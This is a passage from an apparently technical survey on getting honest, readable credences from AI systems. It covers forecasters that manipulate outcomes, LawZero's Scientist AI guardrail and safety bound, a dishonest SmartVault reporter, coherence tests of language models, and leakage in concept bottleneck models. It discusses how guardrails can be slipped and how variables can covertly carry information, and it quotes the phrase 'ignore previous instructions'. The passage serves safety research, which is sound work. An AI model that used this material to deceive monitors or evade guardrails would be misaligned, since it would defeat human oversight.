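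Hudson avoids random choices by having two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores, and the decision maker uses the most favourable forecast for each action. An action that is easier to predict raises all the scores, so a predictor gains nothing by steering the decision towards it. In Othman and Sandholm's example, if one predictor reports 0.2 for the better action and another honestly reports 0.5, the decision maker still takes that action, and the dishonest predictor's final score averages about −0.22. In a toy environment, this kind of training could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

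Hudson's main theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. Predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the decision maker doesn't take. If both predictors wrongly believed that steam would rarely work, competition would not make the agent try it.

### Prices that bring about what they predict

A forecast can also affect an outcome because people react to it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes this doesn't happen, as McCarthy did explicitly in 1956.

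Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast p, and the probability of a run becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

A forecast is honest in this setting if it is still right after publication, so that f(p) = p. This is true of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table compares them with two other forecasts, using the penalty ln(1/p) for giving probability p to what happens:

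| Published forecast of a run | Resulting probability of a run | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

A forecaster that maximizes only its score would publish about 0.97, which exaggerates the danger and makes a run very likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring forecast as close as desired to an honest one, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a two-outcome model and gives a simple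 class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation. Bengio and colleagues instead try to train a predictor without rewarding it for the consequences of its answers.

Markets do better than a lone forecaster on this measure, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues find that market prices end at or near honest forecasts. But in the bank example, 0.1 and 0.9 are both honest forecasts. If the price starts at 0.1 and b is 100, a trader who moves it to 0.9 causes the run that makes the new price right, and expects a profit of about 176. An inspector who reads 0.9 has an accurate forecast, but can't tell from it that the bank would probably have been safe if the price had stayed at 0.1.

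When an agent acts on a market price, there may be no accurate price. Suppose an agent stops a pump whenever the price of "the pump will fail this week" is above 0.5. The pump has an 80% chance of failing if it runs and can't fail if the agent stops it. Any price above 0.5 is too high, because the agent stops the pump, and any other price is too low, because the pump keeps running. Traders could instead bet on whether the pump will fail if the agent keeps it running, and the right price would be 0.8. But the agent would respond to that price by stopping the pump, and the market would refund the bets.

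### Hypotheses that bid for the right to decide

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer propose a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, which can test untried actions without choosing at random. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. For example, it might output "use steam, 0.85".

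The agent has to meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not be higher than its rewards on average. It must also have good evidence against any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. To get this evidence, it has to keep following the hypothesis's recommendation, and the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards has to grow without limit. If e<sub>t</sub> is the agent's estimate at time t, r<sub>t</sub> the reward, h<sub>t</sub> the hypothesis's promise, and M the set of times at which the agent tests the hypothesis, the conditions are

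$$\limsup_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t\le T}(e_t-r_t)\le 0,\qquad \sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t)\to-\infty$$

where the second applies at the times when the agent's estimate is below the promise.

Together, the conditions make the agent learn to use steam. Steam works 9 times in 10, so a hypothesis that promises 0.85 for it will usually do better than promised, and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent's estimate must eventually stay at 0.85 or higher. The agent then has to earn at least that much on average, which it can't do with water.

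An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of that reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance each round. If the hypothesis for water bids 0.50, the hypothesis for steam can win a round once it has saved 0.51, and it then receives 0.9 on average. The allowance therefore lets the agent try steam, which it never did when bets were refunded.

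A hypothesis can need a very long time to save its allowance. In an example from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(ni<sup>2</sup>) in round n, so hypothesis 10 would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> rounds to save 0.50. Designers could choose larger allowances, but the total allowance per round has to shrink towards zero or the agent may overestimate its rewards.

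The criterion does guarantee good results in the long run. If the agent can quickly identify an option that always pays at least 0.6, its average reward will be at least 0.6 in the limit. It also learns the right average value of options it lacks the computing power to predict, such as one that pays 1 when a distant binary digit of π is 1. Against another such agent, it may learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is guaranteed only the payoff it could secure with a fixed action against the worst possible opponent.

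Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer object to requiring random choices partly because minimising regret, the goal that usually accompanies them, can reduce the agent's reward. In one of their examples, the payoffs depend on the probability p that the agent will take option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent certain to take option 1 receives 3/4. If it shifts towards option 2 to eliminate regret, p falls towards 0 and its reward falls to about 1/4.

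Their own agent also has to run dangerous trials. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a reward of 1 for opening both valves, the agent must test it repeatedly, though less and less often. This is acceptable only if no single trial can do irreparable damage.

An inspector could read every hypothesis's wealth and the reward it promises, but a promised reward is a credence only when the reward is 1 if a statement is true and 0 otherwise, as in the bet on π. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer leave open whether a stronger criterion could also provide the coherence of a logical inductor. They conjecture, but have not proved, that logical inductors with pseudorandom choices could be used to build agents that meet their criterion.

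### From the Hayek machine to deep and wide markets

A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to maximise only the reward from its current decision. Market-based reinforcement learning uses resale to reward steps whose benefits come later. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces the idea to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s, in which simple rules bid to post messages on a shared board. Jürgen Schmidhuber let the bidders choose how much to bid. In 1999, Eric Baum's Hayek machine added strict property rights. At each step, the highest bidder buys the right to act and collect the reward, and can then sell that right to the highest bidder at the next step. Later researchers added memory and proved that, with a different type of auction, the market has an equilibrium in which it acts optimally.

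Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their general version a *deep market*. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 10 for picking up a parcel and delivering it. Once the robot is holding the parcel, a program that can deliver it will pay up to 10 to take control. A program that succeeds in picking up the parcel half the time should therefore bid up to 5 for the first step. At equilibrium, each bid equals the expected total reward from that point on.

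A program's bid combines its credence that it will get a reward with the size of that reward, so a reader can't recover the credence from the bid alone. A bid of 5 would be right for a certain reward of 5 or for a 1 in 20 chance of 100. In one variant, separate "consumers" bid for the outcomes they want. If a consumer offered 10 for delivery and a program bid 5, a reader could infer a credence of 0.5, but only if delivery were the only thing that mattered and competition had pushed the bid up to the full expected reward.

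Designers could add a market in factual claims, where anyone could read the price of each claim, such as 0.5 for "the robot will pick up the parcel". But if the bidding programs didn't use these prices, people couldn't use them to explain what the robot did.

In a *wide market*, programs buy only parts of the world, called goods, and don't have to value the rest. For example, a program that turns a tonne of iron ore into two pumps could offer up to 6 for the ore if pumps sell for 3 each. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that these calculations resemble backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a neural network affects the error. They assume that there is an effective method for finding prices that balance all the programs' demands, although this problem is often intractable. They also leave open how to assign ownership of parts of the world that the programs can't observe directly.

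A deep market can provably carry out the same computation as a fully connected neural network, with each layer's weights as the action of one program. A market can therefore be as hard to read as a neural network.

The 2025 paper offers designs without experiments and calls for precise theoretical results on how well they work. It acknowledges that blindly trying large numbers of programs is less efficient than training a network by backpropagation. As a more practical approach, it proposes a market in which language models bid to add the next step to a chain of reasoning, and human feedback determines the final reward. People could read each step, but the bids would still be estimates of reward.

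## Scientist AI, a neural network trained to answer in probabilities

When programs bid for control of an agent, each bid mixes a credence with the size of a reward. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, separates the two in a design called *Scientist AI*. A neural network, the Predictor, only estimates the probabilities of statements, and ordinary code determines what to do with the estimates.

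LawZero's 2025 proposal combined a world model, which would generate causal theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which would answer questions by averaging over those theories. In the 2026 version by Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor supplies all the probabilities, and an Explainer proposes statements to consider in reaching an answer.

### Separating claims from facts

A network trained to continue text learns what people write. If a council keeps calling a bridge safe in its press releases, the network learns to write that the bridge is safe. Scientist AI's first stage, *contextualization*, rewrites the data so that the Predictor never has to treat such a sentence as a fact.

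Each record becomes either a *communication act* or a *factual observation*. A communication act records who said something, where and when, as in "the council's press office stated on 3 May that the bridge is safe". A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven theorem. Most ordinary text becomes communication acts. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page that claims the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. It is true that the page made this claim, but the claim itself should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with so much other data. A web page that contains the words "ignore previous instructions" enters the system as a record of what the page contained, not as an instruction.

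"The bridge is safe", with no speaker attached, is then a latent variable. Suppose its prior probability is 0.7, and the council would call the bridge safe with probability 0.98 if it were and 0.8 if it were not. After the press release, the posterior is

$$P(\text{safe}\mid\text{council says so})=\frac{0.98\times 0.7}{0.98\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.3}\approx 0.74$$

The denominator, about 0.93, is the probability that the council would say so. A model that imitates council text needs only that number. The Predictor should assign a probability of 0.93 to the press release before it comes out, and 0.74 to the claim about the bridge afterward.

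### Answering directly or through an explanation

A query to the Predictor consists of a statement y and a context x. The answer, Q(y | x), approximates the posterior P<sub>n</sub>(y | x), which follows from a prior over causal models and a fixed dataset of n records. The prior could, for example, favour models with short descriptions. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

It can answer in a single pass through the network, which Bengio and colleagues compare to human intuition and expect to be incoherent at times. It can also answer through the Explainer, a second trained model that proposes relevant latent statements. Asked whether the bridge will close within a year, the Explainer might propose "the cables are corroded". If the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3, and gives closure a probability of 0.8 with corroded cables and 0.1 without, the answer is

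$$0.3\times 0.8+0.7\times 0.1=0.31$$

When there are many latent statements, the full sum has too many terms to compute, so the system samples their truth values from the Predictor's probabilities and averages the results. For a mathematical conjecture, the latent statements might form a sketch of a proof.

When a query involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its latent statements. This trains the Predictor to judge facts even in subjects where nearly every record is a communication act.

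### The scaffold and its guardrail

The code around the Predictor is the *scaffold*. It sends queries, calls other tools and chooses which answers to release. Before releasing an answer q in context c, it asks the Predictor how the release would affect a harm H that people have defined:

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{do(release }q))-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\text{do(withhold)})$$

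The logit of a probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer.

Because this rule uses log-odds, it is stricter about unlikely harms than likely ones. With α at 0.5, the scaffold withholds an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.002 (Δ is 0.69), but releases one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 (Δ is 0.41). Designers might therefore want a second limit on the absolute increase. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, which would be false for a system that advises on poisonings.

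When a forecast would affect what it predicts, the scaffold searches for one that the Predictor would still give after the forecast is released. In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank, it may pick 0.1 over 0.6 and 0.9 because 0.1 leads to the least harm, as long as the rule for picking is explicit and auditable.

### A guaranteed interface to opaque weights

Scientist AI guarantees an interface that returns a probability for every query within the length limit. The guardrail acts on the same kind of probabilities that an inspector can request. The interface could cover much more than a Bayesian network can, because a query can be a statement in English, mathematics or code.

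The Predictor computes its probabilities from weights that nobody can read. An engineer could trace the chemical plant's credence of 0.16 to three stored figures, but couldn't do the same for the Predictor's 0.3 for corroded cables. The Explainer's statements and their probabilities provide a partial trace, which ends wherever the network assigns a probability directly. The architecture also doesn't ensure coherence, because the network computes each answer separately. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution.

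Honesty therefore depends on the training objective, which must reach its minimum only at the posterior. This requirement does not supply a formula for the objective, and developers cannot check the Predictor's answers against the exact posterior because it is too hard to compute.

### Training with no stake in the outcome

If developers scored the bank forecaster on its published forecasts, training would favour a network that published 0.97, which would help cause the run. Bengio and colleagues rule out any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing an answer. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers may not use the accuracy of released forecasts to choose between saved versions of it. They may add the outcomes to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. The Predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, because the guardrail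 depends on those answers.

The formal version of this rule, *consequence invariance*, uses symmetry. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. The objective J has to give a Predictor Q the same loss after the reshuffling:

$$J(Q)=J(\sigma Q)$$

An objective that rewarded Predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test.

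A counter that moves up or down by one each second shows what the symmetry excludes. It moves up with whatever probability the Predictor announces, provided this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so a Predictor could steer the counter without making an error. But if the Predictor respects the symmetry between up and down and announces 0.7 at position −5, it must announce 0.3 at +5, so it can't drive the counter toward +10 from both positions. It could still drive the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

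The rule applies to the training process because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors of its own. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that compliance would be hard to certify from a system's answers alone, and they leave open exactly how the formal rule relates to the plain ban on consequence-based signals.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The safety argument also has to cover imperfect Predictors. A Predictor counts as *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. The theorem states that, at every step t of training,

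$$P(\text{the Predictor at step }t\text{ is dangerous})\ \le\ C\times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss among randomly initialised networks. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share at any level. At step t, the dangerous share at every level of loss is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all levels. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

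The argument therefore depends on whether C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 safety-critical turns in each conversation. If 1 Predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

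The paper presents the figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's errors often have a common cause, and without independence the share could be far larger. If 1 Predictor in 100 underestimated harms that build up slowly, that one flaw could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share would be 0.01. The paper's appendix similarly acknowledges that the share can be much larger if harmful errors lie in directions where networks can vary widely with little change in loss.

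The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only through accidental correlations. Researchers could test the claim that R is small by looking for dangerous Predictors within a narrow range of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it. Drawing random networks and counting the dangerous ones would reveal little about R at low loss, where a useful Predictor would be, because random networks almost never predict well.

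The argument also does not cover harms that one ordinary mistake could cause, such as a wrong answer about a valve in a chemical plant. It requires the ideal posterior to be safe behind the same guardrail over the whole period of use, which a limit on each answer doesn't ensure. Twenty answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds of harm would all pass a threshold of 0.5. If the increases added up, they would raise the probability of harm from one in a million to about 0.3%.

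### What remains to be built

The rest of the design depends on contextualization, which still has no finished algorithm. Some records would also be hard to classify. For example, a sensor log that a company publishes could be a measurement or only the company's claim about one.

If the program labels a falsified log as a measurement, the posterior will treat the falsehood as certain. The safety bound would not reflect the resulting danger, because it is calculated from that same posterior. If the program labels almost everything as a claim, few facts will remain to show which speakers are reliable. The paper recommends checks on data quality and caution where errors seem likely, but such checks would also need an algorithm.

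The case for accuracy also has gaps. Bengio and colleagues prove that unjustified confidence, such as an answer below 0.05 where the posterior is above 0.1, becomes rare with enough training. However, the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries people make, and this is most of what a sceptic would doubt.

People also have to define the harm H. The paper acknowledges that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation might amount to a solution to alignment. The design therefore relies on the Predictor to consider several readings of an imperfect definition. The paper leaves malicious queries, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents built on top of a Predictor to later work.

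LawZero's July 2026 paper reports no experiments and presents no trained Predictor. Its list of future work includes the first tests of contextualization and of whether the Predictor avoids unjustified confidence. Because the guarantees assume training on contextualized data alone, the Predictor can't start from an existing language model. Developers could still fine-tune one with the new objective to look for early evidence of a benefit. The 2025 proposal planned a guardrail built in roughly this way as a short-term step.

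### The reply on eliciting latent knowledge

In the SmartVault, a reporter trained on human labels may learn to give the answer the owner would believe. Scientist AI treats "the owner says the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is in the vault" as different statements with different posteriors. This improves on training with human labels because the owner's mistakes become evidence about the owner instead of wrong answers for the network to copy.

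Bengio and colleagues add that the Explainer makes dishonesty harder because it has to output the latent claims behind an answer, and the Predictor's probabilities for those claims affect the result. If an explanation doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which the objective penalises.

A consistent set of false probabilities would escape this penalty. Suppose the camera shows a diamond after the vault has carried out a strange series of actions, and compare two sets of answers:

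| Statement | Honest answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| The footage is genuine | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| The diamond is there, if the footage is genuine | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The diamond is there, if the footage is fake | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The diamond is there | 0.36 | 0.94 |

Apart from rounding, both columns satisfy the laws of probability exactly. They differ in how well they match the posterior, but in the cases that matter the data never record whether the footage was genuine. Developers can compute a loss only from their records and the consistency of the answers. If both ways of answering fit those equally well, developers cannot use the loss to choose between them, which is the same kind of tie that the impossibility theorem relies on.

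The paper's best response is that the prior should break the tie by favoring the shorter description. The same words name both the latent fact and the content of people's claims about it, and they appear with measurements, paraphrases and translations in many contexts, so a version of "the footage is genuine" with a hidden exception for clever tampering would need a longer description. This is plausible, but it assumes that names keep their meaning, which the paper says developers should test. The Game of Life example also showed that the dishonest program can be the shorter one.

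Bengio and colleagues rely on the safety bound for beliefs that the network can't express in words. A hidden optimiser inside the network would have to make many coordinated errors about harm, and they argue that Predictors with such patterns of error are rare. The doubts about R therefore apply to this reply too.

### How coherent language models are already

Researchers can also measure the coherence of existing language models that haven't had this training. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), a single-author preprint, relates such tests to earlier work. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues checked models for logical consistency on tasks without known answers. Paleka and colleagues then developed scores for forecasters based on arbitrage, the sure profit a trader could make from contradictory forecasts.

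The new test compares a model's direct answer with the answer implied by its own probabilities for a latent variable. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. The model has to estimate the probability of closure, the probability that one source, a newspaper, is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. Potash asks every question in a separate call, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. The correct answers agree:

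$$0.258\times 0.114+0.742\times 0.374\approx 0.307$$

Seven models each answered 1,590 prompts. The table gives the mean gap in log-odds between direct and decomposed answers. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. Potash used items that came in three wordings to estimate the gap that persists after removing the noise from rewording.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap | Persistent gap clearly above zero? | Reasoning tokens per answer |
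|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | No | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | Yes | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | No | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | Yes | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | No | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Yes | 1,100 |

The persistent gap is a root-mean-square over a subset of the items, so a few large errors can push it above the mean gap, as they do for DeepSeek.

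GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap. GLM's answers mostly vary with the wording, so averaging several attempts would help, but Gemini's stay inconsistent however the question is worded. A fixed correction would not help much, because the persistent errors differ from item to item. Longer reasoning about the same question also did not make answers more coherent.

The gaps were close to zero on simple items that included every number. They were largest, averaging 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, when a model had to combine several linked claims from sources whose reliability the prompt described only in words.

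These results give little support to the idea that reasoning through latent statements makes an ordinary model more accurate. The decomposed answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. An Explainer attached to such a model could introduce as many errors as it removed. The gap between the two answers is more useful, because a large gap is a sign that the direct answer may be far off. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with a gap of at most 0.1. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong.

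The guardrail needs answers about the effects of actions, and the test contains a few such questions. The models nearly always got them right, but DeepSeek and GLM each made one mistake about batteries. Asked what fraction would keep their capacity if technicians imposed slow charging, DeepSeek answered 0.67, the rate among batteries that had been charged slowly. Those batteries came mostly from the better production line in the data, so their rate was higher than the right answer, about 0.61.

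The estimates of persistent gaps come from only 83 cases, and the models ran at different reasoning settings. The test items are also very different from those a guardrail usually handles. Their true probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and the scoring treats any answer below 0.01 as 0.01. A guardrail may have to distinguish 0.001 from 0.002, and the test can't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 would remain coherent at such low probabilities. Coherence also doesn't indicate honesty, since the false answers about the vault would score a gap of zero.

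## Forcing decisions to pass through the readable variables

Even perfectly coherent answers may have no influence on what a system does. Designers can rule this out through the way they connect the system's parts, by giving the component that decides the readable variables and nothing else. Let x be the input, such as an X-ray image, ĉ the variables that people can read, and ŷ the decision. Information then has only one route:

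$$x\ \xrightarrow{\ g\ }\ \hat c\ \xrightarrow{\ f\ }\ \hat y$$

The function g computes the variables from the input, and f computes the decision from the variables. Because f never receives x,

$$P(\hat y\mid \hat c,x)=P(\hat y\mid \hat c)$$

This is the *bottleneck condition*, which requires the decision to be independent of the input given the variables. An engineer can confirm from the code that a system meets it, whatever the two functions have learned. The warehouse robot described earlier fails the condition because its steering network doesn't use the readable model at all.

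The condition covers only what the system believes about the current case. If f is a neural network, the system's general beliefs, such as how strongly a bone spur indicates severe arthritis, are stored in f's weights.

### Concept bottleneck models

The best-studied systems of this kind are *concept bottleneck models*, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), the name also fits a longer line of methods that classify things by their attributes.

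Koh and colleagues tested two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten variables such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it identified 200 species of bird from 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wings are black. Each training example included the true variables and the right answer, which developers can use in three ways:

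- *Independent* training fits g to predict the variables, and separately fits f to predict the answer from the true variables.
- *Sequential* training fits g first and then fits f to g's outputs, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- *Joint* training fits both at once. It minimises the loss on the answer plus λ times the loss on the variables, where λ is a weight that the developers choose.

| Model | X-ray grading error (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
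|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck therefore did not lower accuracy on the X-rays, but lowered it by at least 2.4 percentage points on the birds. The bottleneck models got about 3% of bird attributes wrong, compared with about 9% for probes on the standard network.

People can correct the variables while the model is in use. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite that variable, and f recomputes the grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated this, correcting two of the ten variables cut the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. When all ten were corrected, independent training gave the best results, because f had learned from true values. But in a joint model with a very low λ, correcting the variables slightly increased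 the error.

### How a credence can carry other information

Corrections can make a model worse because of *leakage*, in which a variable passes information to the decision beyond what its name describes. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of an animal classifier with the variables "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values don't distinguish them.

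Suppose the photos are blurry and the right credence in "fur" is 0.72 for both cats and dogs. If g reports 0.73 for cats and 0.71 for dogs, f can learn to answer "cat" above 0.72 and "dog" below it. Joint training strengthens the code because the distortion raises the average loss on "fur" by only about 0.00025, while telling the animals apart lowers the loss on the answer by up to ln 2 (about 0.69) if cats and dogs are equally common.

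The bottleneck condition still holds, because the photo affects the decision only through the variables. But an inspector who reads 0.73 learns that the animal probably has fur, which is unrelated to why the model predicted "cat". A larger λ may not help, because the penalty for the code falls with the square of the distortion. If f were sensitive enough, reporting 0.721 and 0.719 would carry the same message at a hundredth of the penalty. Correcting "fur" to 1 erases the message and may make the prediction worse.

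Leakage can occur even if g never trains on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits with all the 4s and 5s removed. They trained g to recognise 4s and 5s, so the true value of both variables was always "no". They then trained f to tell odd digits from even ones using only g's two credences. The true values would have allowed 50% accuracy, but f reached 69% with the credences. g's credence that an image shows a 4 depends on how closely the digit resembles a 4, and a digit's shape is also a clue to whether it is odd.

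In a second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had variables for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two quantities reached 75% accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck model exceeded 90% because its two variables also carried information about the third quantity. Adding an extra, unnamed variable did not reliably remove that information from the named ones.

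Havasi and colleagues measured how often a model got all of a bird's attributes right. *Soft* models pass credences to f, while *hard* models pass only yes or no.

| Model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

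The third model named the right species for 82% of the photos but almost never described the bird correctly. Koh and colleagues used the same λ for their joint bird model and reported that it got about 97% of individual attributes right, so high average accuracy on attributes can hide this problem.

### Hard values, rounding and averaging

Hard variables remove the code in the "fur" example, because 0.73 and 0.71 both become "yes". *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used test data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the answer. A model with soft variables still classified the data accurately, but with hard variables the accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should.

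Hard values can still carry unintended information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random rules for dividing up images of digits, and again had models classify the digits as odd or even. With one random rule, accuracy was 56% for hard values and 59% for soft ones, and with 100 rules it rose to 78% and 92%.

Coarse rounding is a compromise between precise credences and yes-or-no values. Ten credences with two decimal places can take about 10<sup>20</sup> combinations of values, the same credences rounded to the nearest 0.1 can take 26 billion, and ten yes-or-no values can take 1,024. But joint training could still move two credences to opposite sides of a rounding boundary, for example to 0.74 and 0.76. Rounding also discards the small differences in risk that a guardrail needs, since 0.001 and 0.002 would both become 0.

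Havasi and colleagues' hard models keep the credences without passing them to f. The system draws 200 combinations of yes-or-no values according to g's credences, runs f on each, and averages the results. With one variable, the average approaches

$$\hat y = 0.73\,f(\text{yes})+0.27\,f(\text{no})$$

Changing 0.73 to 0.71 can now change the probability of "cat" by at most 0.02, so the number has the effect a credence should have. Small distortions in many variables could still add up, but f is trained on true values, so training doesn't reward g for producing these distortions.

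The basic hard model is less accurate than the best soft ones, partly because it predicts each attribute separately and can't represent that fur and scales exclude each other. The *autoregressive* version predicts the attributes in order, using the earlier values to predict each later one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy on birds, but the reported times suggest that it took about five times as much computing to train as the soft models. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes a later design that models the variables together to avoid the slow process of predicting them one by one.

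Another remedy keeps soft values but limits what they can contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes models in which an extra component predicts each internal value from the true state of its concept alone. If that prediction is exact, the value can't carry any other information.

Researchers also need to measure how much leakage remains. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer y that the soft values ĉ add to the hard values c:

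$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the example with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the hard values leave 1 bit of uncertainty and the soft values leave none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

A low score doesn't establish faithfulness. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied a related measure to four architectures, with one training run each. Three scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so nothing has to leak through them.

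### When the variables leave something out

The bottleneck condition says nothing about accuracy, which also depends on whether the variables contain everything relevant in the input. For the true variables c and the true answer y, Havasi and colleagues write this second condition as I(y; x | c) = 0. They measure how nearly it holds with a completeness score:

$$C=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

A score of 1 means the input adds nothing to the variables. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real sets of concepts are usually incomplete. For example, a model with no variable for scales will struggle to recognise reptiles.

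Designers can make up for missing variables with a *side channel*, which passes extra, unnamed values to f. Havasi and colleagues trained bird-identification models on only some of the attributes. With 100 unnamed yes-or-no variables added, the models matched the accuracy of leaky soft models. Users could switch the channel off, but the system then estimated the unnamed values from the named ones and lost the extra accuracy.

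Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel might carry information about a named concept and so interfere with corrections, but Havasi and colleagues found that corrections still worked well in their tests. However, an active side channel breaks the bottleneck condition needed for guaranteed access, because the system can then base its decisions on information that nobody can read.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts some leakage as benign if the model stays accurate and corrections still help. Developers can encourage this by also training the model to answer well when all the variables have their true values. In reply, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proves that corrections can do unlimited harm even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions. It also points out that people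 rarely correct every variable.

Correcting only some of a system's false beliefs can do harm, even in a system without leakage. For example, a tank's inlet and drain are both open, so the tank is safe. The system wrongly believes that both are shut, so it also predicts that the tank is safe. If an engineer corrects only the belief about the inlet, the system believes that water is coming in and can't get out, and it predicts an overflow. Correcting the belief about the drain as well restores the correct prediction.

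Verghese and colleagues add a training penalty for any correction that increases the loss. Combined with Espinosa Zarlenga's method, the penalty made harmful partial corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy. However, leakage can still hide the reason for a decision even when it doesn't make corrections harmful.

### Language models with a concept layer

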